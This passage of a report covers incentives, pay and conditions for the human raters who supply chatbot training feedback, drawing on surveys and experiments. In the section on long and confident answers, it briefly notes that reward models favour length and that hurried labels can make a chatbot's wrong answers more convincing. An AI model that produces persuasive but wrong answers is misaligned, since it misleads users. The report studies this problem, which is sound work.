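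Their proof assumes that workers notice only which answer they prefer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that workers also notice features that take no effort to judge, such as an answer's length and formatting. They prove that when workers can coordinate on such features, no scheme that relies only on workers' reports can guarantee that careful, honest reporting pays best.

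Suppose all three workers in Ana's case choose the longer answer, A is longer than B, and C could be any length. C is then longer than B two times in three and longer than A one time in three, so Ana expects 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. This is more than the 0.4 she expected for honest work, because comparisons based on length never contradict one another, as honest opinions sometimes do. Peer prediction will reward this bias even if the workers don't conspire and all sincerely prefer longer answers. The worry is realistic, since NVIDIA's English reward model also seemed to favour long answers.

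Workers' uncertainty is another difficulty. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that schemes that reward honesty when a worker simply prefers one answer can fail when her confidence varies. A worker who only slightly prefers A may earn more by reporting B.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. The buyer occasionally checks a worker's report against a trusted evaluator's and pays for agreement, and pays a flat rate for unchecked reports. They prove that this needs fewer trusted checks than adding such checks to the existing peer-prediction schemes. It had worked well over three years in a large university class where students graded one another. But a teaching assistant can roughly judge an essay's quality, whereas for close preferences a trusted evaluator has the same problem as Liu and colleagues' expert.

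Experiments with people give mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which people reported truthfully, and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes experiments by Weaver and Prelec, who asked people which names they recognised, some of them invented. People claimed fewer of the invented names after hearing that a scoring system would reward truthful answers, even though nobody explained how it worked, and even when the experimenters paid them for every name they claimed. The announcement itself may therefore explain much of the effect, although accuracy also improved in a version where people only saw their scores as they went along.

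### Workers with a stake in the result

The workers discussed so far care about pay and effort, not about what the chatbot learns. A worker who does care may be diligent and still misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example like this one. One worker values only brevity and another only warmth. The developer can train the chatbot in style A, which scores 0.5 on each quality, or style B, which scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The developer adds up the two workers' reported values for each style and chooses the style with the higher total. If both workers are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75.

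Now the first worker pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity. His reported value for A falls from 0.5 to 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. He gains 0.25, and the other worker loses all of her 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such worker among any number of honest ones can make an existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly.

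A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, any strategyproof method can give k workers as little as 1/k of the benefit they would get from the best policy. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. With ten workers whose tastes differ, following one of them could lose nine tenths of the possible benefit.

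They compromise by estimating how much each worker values each quality and taking the median. If five workers give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last worker claims 500 instead, the mean jumps to 102 but the median stays at 3. Under some further assumptions, workers gain less from lying as each supplies more labels, and the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of workers and labels grow. But the method requires enough labels from each worker to estimate her values separately, and the workers on NVIDIA's dataset averaged only about 19 to 32 judgments each. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest scores already partly protects against one extreme rater.

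It's unclear how often paid workers misreport for such reasons. Someone paid a few dollars an hour to rate answers for a client she can't name has little reason to steer the model. The risk is greater when feedback comes from people who will use the chatbot or have a cause to promote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators can become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

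Ordinary users are also harder to manage, because they have no contract and the developer can't give them golden questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger one. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also uses weighting instead of payment, adjusting each person's weight over repeated rounds to encourage truthful answers.

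### Whose answer counts as correct

All these schemes need a standard for paying workers or weighting their feedback, such as a reward model's confident prediction, an expert's opinion, or the answers of a stronger model or other workers. A contract can give workers a reason to meet the standard, but it can't show that the standard is right.

A careful worker might honestly disagree with the official answer on an average of two golden questions in ten, perhaps because she comes from a country where people find a blunt reply rude. She would then have a 68 per cent chance of scoring at least eight out of ten, compared with 99 per cent for the careful worker in the first example. If the bonus requires a perfect score, her chance of getting it is 11 per cent. To the buyer, she looks like someone who isn't paying attention. Paying her more can't fix this, because she is already careful. She can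 raise her score only by guessing what the buyer wants to hear. A buyer that hires only people who agree with its own researchers will never see her labels.

Golden questions with clearer answers would be fairer to the careful worker, but they would check her work only where nearly everyone agrees. She would pass self-consistency monitoring, because she gives the same honest answer twice, but so would a worker who always picks the longer answer. To fail that worker but pass the careful one, the buyer has to decide which reasons for preferring an answer are good.

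## Who does the work and what it pays

Each of the four views assumes something about the workers. Flexible work suits someone who has a salary better than someone who relies on the work to pay the rent. A buyer can hold pay down more easily when its workers have few other jobs available, and a contract has to offer at least as much as the best of those jobs. Researchers have surveyed workers about their circumstances, but nobody has a list of all data workers, so the surveys cover only the people researchers could reach.

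### How researchers find data workers

Researchers most often survey these workers by posting a questionnaire as a paid task on a crowd-work platform. DiPLab, a research group based in France, has done this in several countries. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, compared workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. They collected 283 questionnaires from Venezuelans on Microworkers and Clickworker between 2020 and 2022, and 477 from Brazilians on Microworkers in 2023. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) used the same two platforms in 2024. Its 133 questions took about half an hour to answer. 639 people completed the questionnaire and another 308 answered part of it, so its percentages are based on varying numbers of respondents.

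This method reaches people who are active on the platform and have time for a long questionnaire. It misses those who have given up or lost their accounts, and it can't easily reach workers on managed platforms such as Outlier, where the vendor decides which tasks appear. Much of the work on open platforms is also not AI training. Egyptian workers on them are paid to label images and rate adverts, but also to watch videos and like posts.

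AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed American workers. They tested their questions on union members, then circulated the survey on social media and through workers' networks between April and July 2025. They received answers from 160 people at 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. The workers had job titles such as AI trainer, search quality rater and LLM evaluator, and their jobs are closer to chatbot feedback than most of the Egyptian tasks. But people who see a union's posts may be unhappier than their colleagues, and only about a fifth of these workers were independent contractors, while most were employees of a vendor.

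The smallest survey, *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025), covers 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. Mushro, who is affiliated with the annotation company Sapien AI, recruited them through online communities between May and August 2025 and asked them to pass the survey on.

The widest survey is by Fairwork (2025), which questioned 776 workers in 100 countries for its latest ratings of 16 online work platforms. Fairwork took up to 70 people from each global platform and spread them fairly evenly across continents. This sample covers many kinds of worker, but a small platform can count for as much in the averages as a very large one. The platforms also include freelancing sites, where people sell design or translation.

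For GIZ's 2026 report on South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, the Aapti Institute drew on published research, and on consultations and interviews with workers, organisers, researchers and journalists. It did not survey workers, and the consultations and interviews can identify problems but can't show how many workers have them.

### Education, age and gender

| Survey | Place and date | People | Women | With a degree | Dependence on the income |
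|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casilli and colleagues | Venezuela, 2020–22 | 283 | About a third | Over half | Main income for three quarters |
| Casilli and colleagues | Brazil, 2023 | 477 | Almost two thirds | As many as had only finished secondary school | Only income for about a third |
| Raymond and colleagues | Egypt, 2024 | 639 | 24% | 70% | Three quarters need it to pay their bills |
| Fairwork | 100 countries, 2024–25 | 776 | – | – | Main income for 58% |
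| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | United States, 2025 | 160 | 52% | – | 45% have no other job |
| Mushro | Latin America, 2025 | 30 | 68.8% | – | 71.4% have two or more jobs |

The surveys are most consistent on age and education. About three quarters of the Egyptian workers were between 18 and 34, and 70 per cent of the Venezuelan workers were under 35. Many of the Venezuelan graduates had studied engineering or computing. Accounts of Brazil differ somewhat. *Microwork in Brazil*, by Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, puts the share of graduates at three in five.

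Workers with degrees don't always get tasks that use them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed a scientist whose vendor had recruited people with doctorates in particular areas of biology, then given them the same tasks as everyone else. In Egypt, only 81 of 666 people had another job that employers would usually consider highly skilled. Some Egyptian workers told Raymond and colleagues they thought hiding their degrees would get them more tasks, and one asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?"

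The gender balance varied by country. Men outnumbered women by three to one in Egypt and two to one in Venezuela, while most of the Brazilian workers were women. Casilli and colleagues link the difference between Venezuela and Brazil to their economies. Venezuela's collapse affected nearly everyone, and young men with technical training put a lot of time and skill into platform work, which had become their main source of income. In Brazil, which is richer but more unequal, platform work attracted people whom formal employers had passed over, including many mothers.

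How workers are recruited can also change the result. Almost everyone who answered Mushro through Mechanical Turk or the survey service Qualtrics was a man, yet 68.8 per cent of the respondents were women. Perhaps only 16 of the 30 people in the sample answered the question, since 11 out of 16 gives 68.8 per cent and no whole number out of 30 does. The survey is useful for its descriptions of women's working days, but it can't show what share of Latin American annotators are women.

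### Care duties and the hours of work

Many workers have people to look after, and supporters of flexible work often mention parents. A safety evaluator in Pennsylvania told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she works while her daughter plays and naps because childcare would cost too much. In Brazil, women were more likely than men to be unemployed and to have childcare duties.

Tasks don't always appear at convenient times, though. Mushro describes María, a 34-year-old mother of two in Caracas who also looks after her own mother. She logs in to Remotasks at four in the morning because the tasks may be gone 15 minutes later. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal says that Outlier sometimes announced new tasks at one in the morning and that others had taken them all before the worker woke up. Such workers can in theory choose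 their hours, but in practice they have to be free when the work arrives. The Indian experiment with speech recording avoided this problem by promising each woman a month of tasks.

Among the Egyptian workers surveyed, half of the women checked for new tasks more than once a day, compared with 38 per cent of the men, yet the women earned slightly less. 21 per cent of the women had no other job, compared with 10 per cent of the men. Women also worked about an hour less per week, and the survey doesn't show whether they earned less because they had less time or because they got worse tasks.

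### How much workers depend on the money

Scale describes earnings on Outlier as supplementary, and many data workers do have another job. In a survey of people who use several platforms, reported by UCLA Anderson Review, about 60 per cent did the work alongside something else. In the American union's survey, 37 per cent had one additional job and 18 per cent had at least two.

But workers can still need a second income. Nearly half of the Egyptians had another job, usually full-time, and they spent only 12.3 hours a week on platforms on average. Yet three quarters needed the money to pay their bills, and 83 per cent gave financial need as their main reason for doing the work. Researchers who ask only which job is the main one will miss this need.

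The other jobs open to these workers are often poor. Forty per cent of the Brazilians were unemployed, had no occupation or worked informally, without the protections of a regular job. Half had worked informally at least twice in their careers, and their families' average income was about 30 per cent below that of the general population.

In richer countries, health can limit people's choices as much as the local economy does. A third of the American respondents had a disability. One had caught COVID three times while working on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and had gone back to working online. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes workers who couldn't find other jobs because they were disabled, pregnant or newly graduated. It reports that some companies recruit disabled people through local government schemes and that these workers are less likely to quit, since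 the job is often their last resort. These findings support both the view that flexible work helps workers and the view that buyers have power over them.

### What an hour pays

In 2017, the United Nations' International Labour Organization surveyed 3,500 platform workers in 75 countries, in one of the largest studies of their pay. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, cite its average hourly pay by region: $4.70 in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $1.33 in Africa. The workers were all on the same international platforms. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the gap partly to stronger competition among workers in poorer countries, and partly to buyers who reserve some of the best-paid tasks for certain countries, most often in North America.

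Seven years later, the Egyptian workers averaged $1.22 an hour. Raymond and colleagues compare this with the ILO's average of $4.43, but the African average of $1.33 is a fairer comparison. By that measure, pay has fallen slightly even before adjusting for inflation, although Egyptian pay may already have been below the African average in 2017.

The median wage in the American survey was $15 an hour in 2025. That is 12 times what the Egyptians earned, but most of the Americans had jobs at vendors, while most of the Egyptians were doing tiny tasks. Part-time employees had a median wage of $14.60. Independent contractors had a median of $20.50 but no right to the minimum wage or overtime. Specialists can earn several times as much.

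A worker paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week would earn $22,620 over a full year, but work is rarely that steady. Raymond and colleagues grouped the Egyptian workers by how much their income had varied over three months, and the largest group had the most extreme swings. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4 per cent had earned more than $300.

### Counting the unpaid hours

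An hourly rate usually covers only the time that a vendor agrees to pay for. The effective hourly wage divides total pay by all hours worked, including unpaid search, training and waiting:

effective wage = advertised wage × paid hours / all hours

AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on a platform and were paid for 14.8 of them. At an advertised $15 an hour, such a worker would earn $222 a week, or $9.78 for each hour spent on the platform.

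John, a British student interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, started on Outlier at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which brought his effective wage down to $11.25. Other Outlier workers estimated their effective wages at about $4 in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These estimates come from people willing to talk to a reporter about bad conditions.

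| Case | Paid time out of all time | What an advertised $15 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| American on the median of 29 paid hours, with 3 hours of unpaid waiting | 29 of 32 hours | $13.59 |
| The same worker with 8 hours of unpaid waiting | 29 of 37 hours | $11.76 |
| John on Outlier | 36 of 48 hours | $11.25 |
| ILO survey, 2017 | 40 of 60 minutes | $10.00 |
| 2022 study cited by AlgorithmWatch | 14.8 of 22.7 hours | $9.78 |

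The two American cases are realistic. In the union's survey, 66 per cent of respondents waited at least three hours a week for tasks, and 26 per cent waited more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid when no tasks were available. More than half also took unpaid qualification tests.

The ILO figure in the table comes from VoxEU, which reports that workers spent an average of 20 minutes of every hour on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and checking clients' reputations. Fairwork (2022) found an average of more than 8.5 unpaid hours a week among the 613 workers it surveyed in 84 countries. Rani, an ILO economist, gives a similar figure, eight hours, for freelancers. In the same Fairwork survey, about 40 per cent of workers named looking for clients or tasks as their most common unpaid activity, and 16.5 per cent named applying for jobs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's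 *New Fairwork study exposes the precarious working conditions of online work platforms*. People on a managed feedback project search less because the vendor assigns the tasks, but they may spend longer on training and waiting.

It isn't always clear which hours to count. A worker who watches an empty screen for three hours in case a task appears has lost those hours, while one who leaves the screen on while cooking dinner has lost much less. Workers answering questionnaires also have to remember or guess their hours, and those who feel badly paid may remember more of them.

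In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Hara, Adams and colleagues calculated wages from task logs rather than workers' memories. The logs came from a browser plug-in that 2,676 workers had installed, and covered 3.8 million tasks. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent of workers earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum wage.

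Unpaid time greatly affects such figures because the tasks are so short. Suppose a worker completes 20 tasks in 30 minutes for 10 cents each. Counting only those minutes, she earns $4 an hour. But if she also spends 15 minutes looking for the tasks, 10 on a broken task and 5 on one the buyer rejects, she earns $2 for a full hour. Someone with one eight-hour task would lose much less time between tasks.

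Hara and colleagues also found that the average buyer paid more than $11 an hour. The median wage could still be $2 because the buyers who paid least posted far more work. For example, if nine researchers each post 100 tasks at $12 an hour and one company posts 99,100 equally long tasks at $2, the average buyer pays $11 but the average task pays $2.09.

Some managed platforms also reduce effective pay by limiting the time they pay for. A worker for the vendor Telus said that if a video took ten minutes to check and the system allowed five, Telus paid for only five. At $14 an hour, a rate other Telus workers reported, the effective wage would be $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, tasks expired at their time limit and workers who hadn't finished earned nothing. One worker had two hours to provoke bad behaviour from a model and would have earned nothing for failing.

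Workers may also wait a long time for their money or never receive it. In Fairwork's latest survey, 31.2 per cent of respondents had at some point not been paid and 38 per cent had been paid late. One Egyptian worker said that earnings from Microsoft's crowdsourcing system stayed with Clickworker for 39 days before reaching PayPal, then took until the start of the next month to reach a bank card. Another 120 people in that survey had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money.

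### Three ways to judge the pay

Whether these wages are fair depends on the comparison, even with the simplest standard, the local minimum wage. Egyptian data workers earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, 40 per cent of the country's monthly minimum wage of about $147. But they worked only 12.3 hours a week. For a 40-hour week, the minimum wage comes to about 85 cents an hour, so their $1.22 an hour was more than 40 per cent above it.

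The hourly rate is legal by local standards, but the monthly earnings don't provide a full income. This shortfall matters because 88 per cent of workers in the ILO's 2017 survey wanted more online work, on average another 12 hours a week. The World Bank concludes that people who do small online tasks in poorer countries "could earn" more than the legal minimum, though this depends on whether they can find enough tasks.

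In the United States, whether the pay meets the minimum wage depends on the state and on unpaid time. A wage of $15 is more than twice the federal minimum, but with three hours of unpaid waiting a week, the worker in the table earns $13.59, slightly less than Missouri's mid-2025 minimum of $13.75. In the American survey, 16 of the 22 people who had worked out their own effective wage (73 per cent) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. This is a small sample, and people who suspected they were underpaid had more reason to do the calculation.

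Fairwork has a point for platforms that can show that most of their workers earn at least their local minimum wage. Only four of the 16 platforms earned it. Three are freelancing sites, and the fourth is Translated, the translation company that supplied workers for some of NVIDIA's comparisons. A missing point doesn't prove that a platform pays less than the minimum. Appen showed Fairwork that it had a minimum wage policy, but Fairwork awards the point only to platforms that have also shown that they pay on time for all completed work. The point also doesn't always reflect what workers receive. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelancing site, raised its total score from 1 to 8 out of 10 mainly by rewriting its terms, and Fairwork says it still needs to check whether workers benefit.

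A living wage is a stricter standard. It is the amount a full-time worker needs to live decently, so it depends on local prices and household size. Scale AI told Forbes in 2023 that it was committed to paying "a living wage", according to AlgorithmWatch.

The evaluator in Pennsylvania said her household's bills came to $3,800 a month. One person working 40 hours a week would have to earn about $22 an hour before tax to cover them. The median American respondent earned about $1,885 a month. Hers is only one family's budget, but other answers also suggest that the pay often falls short. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care, and 22 per cent had at some time been homeless because they couldn't afford housing. The survey doesn't show how many of them were homeless while doing data work. In Egypt, 47 per cent of data workers' households had less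 than 8,000 Egyptian pounds a month from all sources, little more than one person's minimum wage of 7,000.

The pay looks best by the third standard, which is what the worker could earn elsewhere. The Egyptians' $1.22 an hour was above the national average of $1.01. In Venezuela, even solving captchas compared well with local wages because the platforms paid in a stable foreign currency. But a national average is a crude measure of what a particular worker could earn elsewhere. An Egyptian engineer might find a better-paid job, while someone with a full-time job may have no other way to earn money late in the evening.

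Surveys of current workers are also almost certain to find that the work beats the alternatives, since people with better options will usually have left. Unlike a comparison with alternatives, the minimum wage and the living wage set a floor for pay that doesn't fall when a worker's other options disappear.

Platforms can choose to guarantee hourly pay, even for small crowdsourced tasks. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro report in *How do platforms pay data workers?* that Remotasks offered training and a minimum hourly wage to attract workers in Venezuela between March 2020 and April 2021.

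### Disturbing material

Many workers also worry about what they have to read and watch. In the American survey, 70 per cent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying and animals being tortured said that opting out might leave no tasks to do.

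Employers offered no mental health services to 62 per cent of respondents. Twenty-two per cent had access to online therapy and 11 per cent had paid "wellness time". Only 1 per cent had a limit on how long they spent on sensitive content.

Crowd workers may not know what a task contains before they accept it. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks involving harmful content, such as labelling violent text or red-teaming, and found no shared standard for warning workers. Designers relied on their own sense of what would upset people, and often learned about harm only from workers' reactions after the task. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data.

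These figures measure exposure and support, not illness. GIZ associates repeated exposure with anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and Qian and colleagues cite studies that documented PTSD and burnout. Neither gives the share of data workers affected. To estimate how much illness the content causes, researchers would have to assess workers before they start and again some months later, and compare them with people in similarly paid jobs without such material. A single survey can't separate the effects of the content from those of money worries or earlier illness. One American respondent, for instance, already had complex PTSD and said the work made it worse.

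The harm also varies greatly between tasks. In Brazil, Viana Braz and colleagues list moderating violent and pornographic posts among the worst tasks, but also mention photographing dog excrement at home to train robot vacuum cleaners.

### Suspension and monitoring

Crowd workers can lose their income overnight if a vendor suspends them. In the American survey, 31 per cent of workers had been suspended at some point, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. Vendors often use automated systems to flag workers, who may never learn what they did wrong. One worker on Outlier lost access for three months and, after emailing to ask why, received what looked like a standard reply. The worker then wrote a farewell message to a manager, who had the account restored. This led the worker to suspect that the software had made a mistake.

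Suspended workers can also lose money they have already earned. A man in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier closed his account for an unspecified policy breach while he was waiting to be paid $20 to $30 and never sent him the money. An American worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a man who waited two years to get back into an account that had held nearly $1,000.

Fairwork rated 16 platforms, and half met its standard for explaining such decisions and letting workers appeal. But 40 per cent of the workers in Fairwork's survey didn't know they could appeal. Fear of suspension may also discourage people from complaining together. One worker in Egypt recalled that people who protested about a lower rate "took a ban".

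Monitoring is common too. GIZ describes software that records workers' keystrokes and errors. Outlier has used an on-screen timer that workers have to pause when they go to the toilet. In the American survey, 69 per cent of workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of these limits. Only 14 per cent thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear.

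### What surveys can't yet show

There is no list of all data workers, comparable to a register of addresses, from which statisticians could choose people at random. Without a random sample, they cannot calculate how far a survey's results are likely to be from the truth. A survey can find that 58 per cent of respondents live mainly on online work, but nobody knows how close that is to the share among all data workers.

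Surveys could greatly overstate the share of crowd workers who live on the income. On a hypothetical platform, 900 people each work two hours a week and 100 each work 40 hours and live on what they earn, so the true share is 10 per cent. If the full-timers are five times as likely to see and answer a survey because they log in more often, they will make up about 36 per cent of respondents.

Full-timers in this example make up 10 per cent of workers but do 69 per cent of the hours. The share of workers shows how typical it is to work full-time, while the share of hours shows whose work trains the models. Surveys rarely separate the two measures, so people may correctly describe data work as either a side job or a livelihood.

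Comparisons between countries are also uncertain. The Venezuelan survey used two platforms and the Brazilian one used only Microworkers, so part of the difference between the two groups of workers may come from the platforms. Tubaro and colleagues, who collected 294 questionnaires in Madagascar, warn that differences in how they gathered their data rule out strict comparisons between countries. The Venezuelan and Madagascan surveys date mostly or entirely from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cover a time when few people had a job judging chatbots.

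To get better figures, Raymond and colleagues want national statistics offices to count data workers regularly and work with the ILO to make the results comparable. Vendors could provide data sooner, because many of their systems already record when people log in, how long each task takes and how much each person earns. Researchers could use those records to calculate effective wages on managed platforms, much as Hara and colleagues did for Mechanical Turk, but they would still have to ask workers how many hours they spend looking for work elsewhere.

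## Whether pay and conditions change the quality of feedback

Many critics of the AI industry and many economists who study contracts expect badly treated workers to produce worse data. If so, buyers who pay more or relax deadlines get better labels, and some improvements in conditions could pay for themselves. Otherwise, the case for better conditions rests on fairness alone.

### Higher pay and bonuses for accuracy

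In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested whether higher pay improves the quality of work. They paid people on Mechanical Turk between 1 and 10 cents a task to put jumbled traffic-camera photographs in order. Better-paid workers did more tasks but did them no better, perhaps because they also thought their work was worth more and so felt no better rewarded. In a second experiment, people did more work when they were paid than when they weren't, but the pay rate affected neither the amount nor the quality of their work.

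Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result on the same site. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to find them. Some workers received an extra $1 however well they did. Others received the extra $1 only if they found at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers had found, and a control group got nothing extra. Either payment led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes on average than the control group. Each additional mistake cost the researchers about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the flat payment, because not everyone earned the bonus.

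Bonuses worked only when they were large enough to notice. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, which may explain why an earlier experiment by Shaw and colleagues, with a bonus of 3 cents on top of 30, found almost no improvement. Workers who had to find every mistake that others had found did no better than the control group, possibly because some gave up.

Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 bonus on three other tasks.

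| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes per extra minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per extra minute | More correct answers than with any flat rate |
| Copying out handwriting | No | None clear; accuracy was already 95.2% |
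| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | None clear; accuracy was 75.4% without it |

Researchers who compared four tasks conclude that a bonus helps only when more effort produces better work. Trying harder may not help someone make out a word in an unfamiliar accent. The comparison shows only a correlation, but it gives buyers a cheap test, which is to pay a small group a flat rate first. If the people who take longer do no better, a bonus will probably be wasted.

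This doesn't explain why the flat extra dollar also worked. Ho and colleagues point out that buyers on Mechanical Turk could reject work, so workers treated even a flat rate as something they had to earn. Suppose a second reading would raise a proofreader's chance of being paid from 80 to 95 per cent, but she needs to gain at least 15 cents for it to be worth the effort. If the task pays 50 cents, the extra chance is worth 7.5 cents and she stops after one reading, but if it pays $1.50, the extra chance is worth 22.5 cents and she reads again. Mason and Watts had given their workers extra instructions, which may have made them surer of what would be accepted and so left them no reason to do more for higher pay.

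Another part of the experiment partly supports this account. When the researchers promised the 50 cents to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes than without the promise. But the averages imply that, among workers given this promise, the extra $1 led to about 1.5 more mistakes being found. Fear of rejection can't easily explain that, so some people may simply work harder when the pay is better.

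In other experiments, higher pay did not reliably improve quality. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers an IQ test and found that both too little and too much pay were associated with worse results. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself, but that quality rose when the second of two similar tasks paid a bigger bonus than the first, and fell when it paid a smaller one. Workers may judge a rate by what they earned before. If so, a cut like Mercor's from $21 to $16 could harm the data more than a steady $16 would have.

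The largest of these experiments found no consistent benefit from a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check an AI system's attempts to read greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. Checking a table more carefully should improve accuracy, so the explanation from the proofreading study doesn't obviously account for this result. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

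Comparing chatbot answers combines tasks that extra effort improves with tasks that it doesn't. A worker can find a false date by looking it up, so paying for careful work may help there. More effort won't help her judge which of two jokes most people would find funnier. Higher flat pay is more likely to help where a vendor can suspend workers for poor work, because well-paid workers have more to lose. None of these experiments lasted for weeks or used preference labels for a chatbot.

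### Unclear instructions

Unclear instructions may harm the quality of feedback more than low pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people on Prolific to sort 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get in. One group read only that the entrance must be accessible without another person's help. Another got precise rules, which forbade steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required a handrail on any ramp. A third got an incomplete version of these rules. Some people in each group could also earn a bonus worth two thirds of their base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

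Accuracy was 74.9 per cent with the vague instruction, 76.8 per cent with incomplete rules and 85.6 per cent with precise ones. The bonus raised average accuracy across the groups only from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent, and the gain was statistically clear only among people with precise rules, who reached 86.7 per cent with the bonus. Workers with a bonus spent 27 per cent longer on each image, but the extra time seems to have helped little when people didn't know what to look for.

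The experiment probably overstates the benefit for data quality. One of the researchers set the correct answers by applying the precise rules, so a worker who had the vague instruction and judged a ramp without a handrail usable was marked wrong. The precise rules made workers agree with the person who wrote them, but whether they also made the labels more accurate depends on whether the rules were right.

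Changing the rules halfway through a project should cause a similar problem, because the earlier and later labels follow different standards. Laux and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite a survey in which people who label medical images named unclear instructions as the greatest cause of problems in their daily work. Better instructions are also cheap for a large buyer, which has to write them only once, however many workers use them.

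### Speed and fatigue

Many workers in the American union's survey said their target times were too short for accurate work. This is their own judgment, but *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on labelling, cites experiments that support it. Strict time limits made people less accurate and less satisfied, and long sessions without breaks made their answers more variable. The review also warns against paying the same for every item when some items take much longer, since workers then earn less for their time if they take care over the hard ones.

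There is less evidence from real labelling projects. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people who labelled the emotional tone of texts in successive batches. Early on, each gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, the average had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement among the three had fallen. Repeating a label without thinking would produce this pattern, but one of the three showed only a weak trend, and three people are too few to show how common the problem is.

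Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned a much larger sample of 917 people to different versions of a task. In one version, workers judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same tweets for offensive language. In another, they did so in the opposite order. Workers marked 59.0 per cent of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4 per cent when it came second. Models were also worse at predicting the offensive-language labels when these came second, and the researchers suspect tiredness. But the same was not true of hate-speech labels, so something else about the order may be responsible.

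A buyer may decide to accept some haste. Suppose that, on questions with a correct answer, a careful worker is right 90 per cent of the time and a hurried one 80 per cent. Provided the workers' mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three careful workers will be right 97 per cent of the time, and one of five hurried workers 94 per cent. If the hurried workers take half as long, the buyer pays for five units of time instead of six and loses three percentage points of accuracy.

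### Long and confident answers

Hurried workers who all use the same shortcut will make the same mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. A worker can see at a glance that an answer is long and sounds confident, but may need ten minutes to find a false claim in it. If all the workers judging the same answers go by length, checking for disagreement among them won't reveal the error.

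It is hard to say how much bad conditions contribute to raters' preference for long answers. NVIDIA's workers could look things up and had to explain their scores in writing, yet the reward model trained on their English labels still seemed to favour length. Some careful people presumably like long answers because they cover more. Time pressure may encourage shortcuts such as judging by length, and Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with less time relied more on an AI system's first suggestion. Researchers have also found that training a chatbot on hurried raters' judgments can make its wrong answers more convincing.

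Fact-checking, expert labels and separate scores for style can all help reduce the bias, but a buyer that wants workers to check facts also has to pay for the time they spend doing it.

### Work handed to a chatbot

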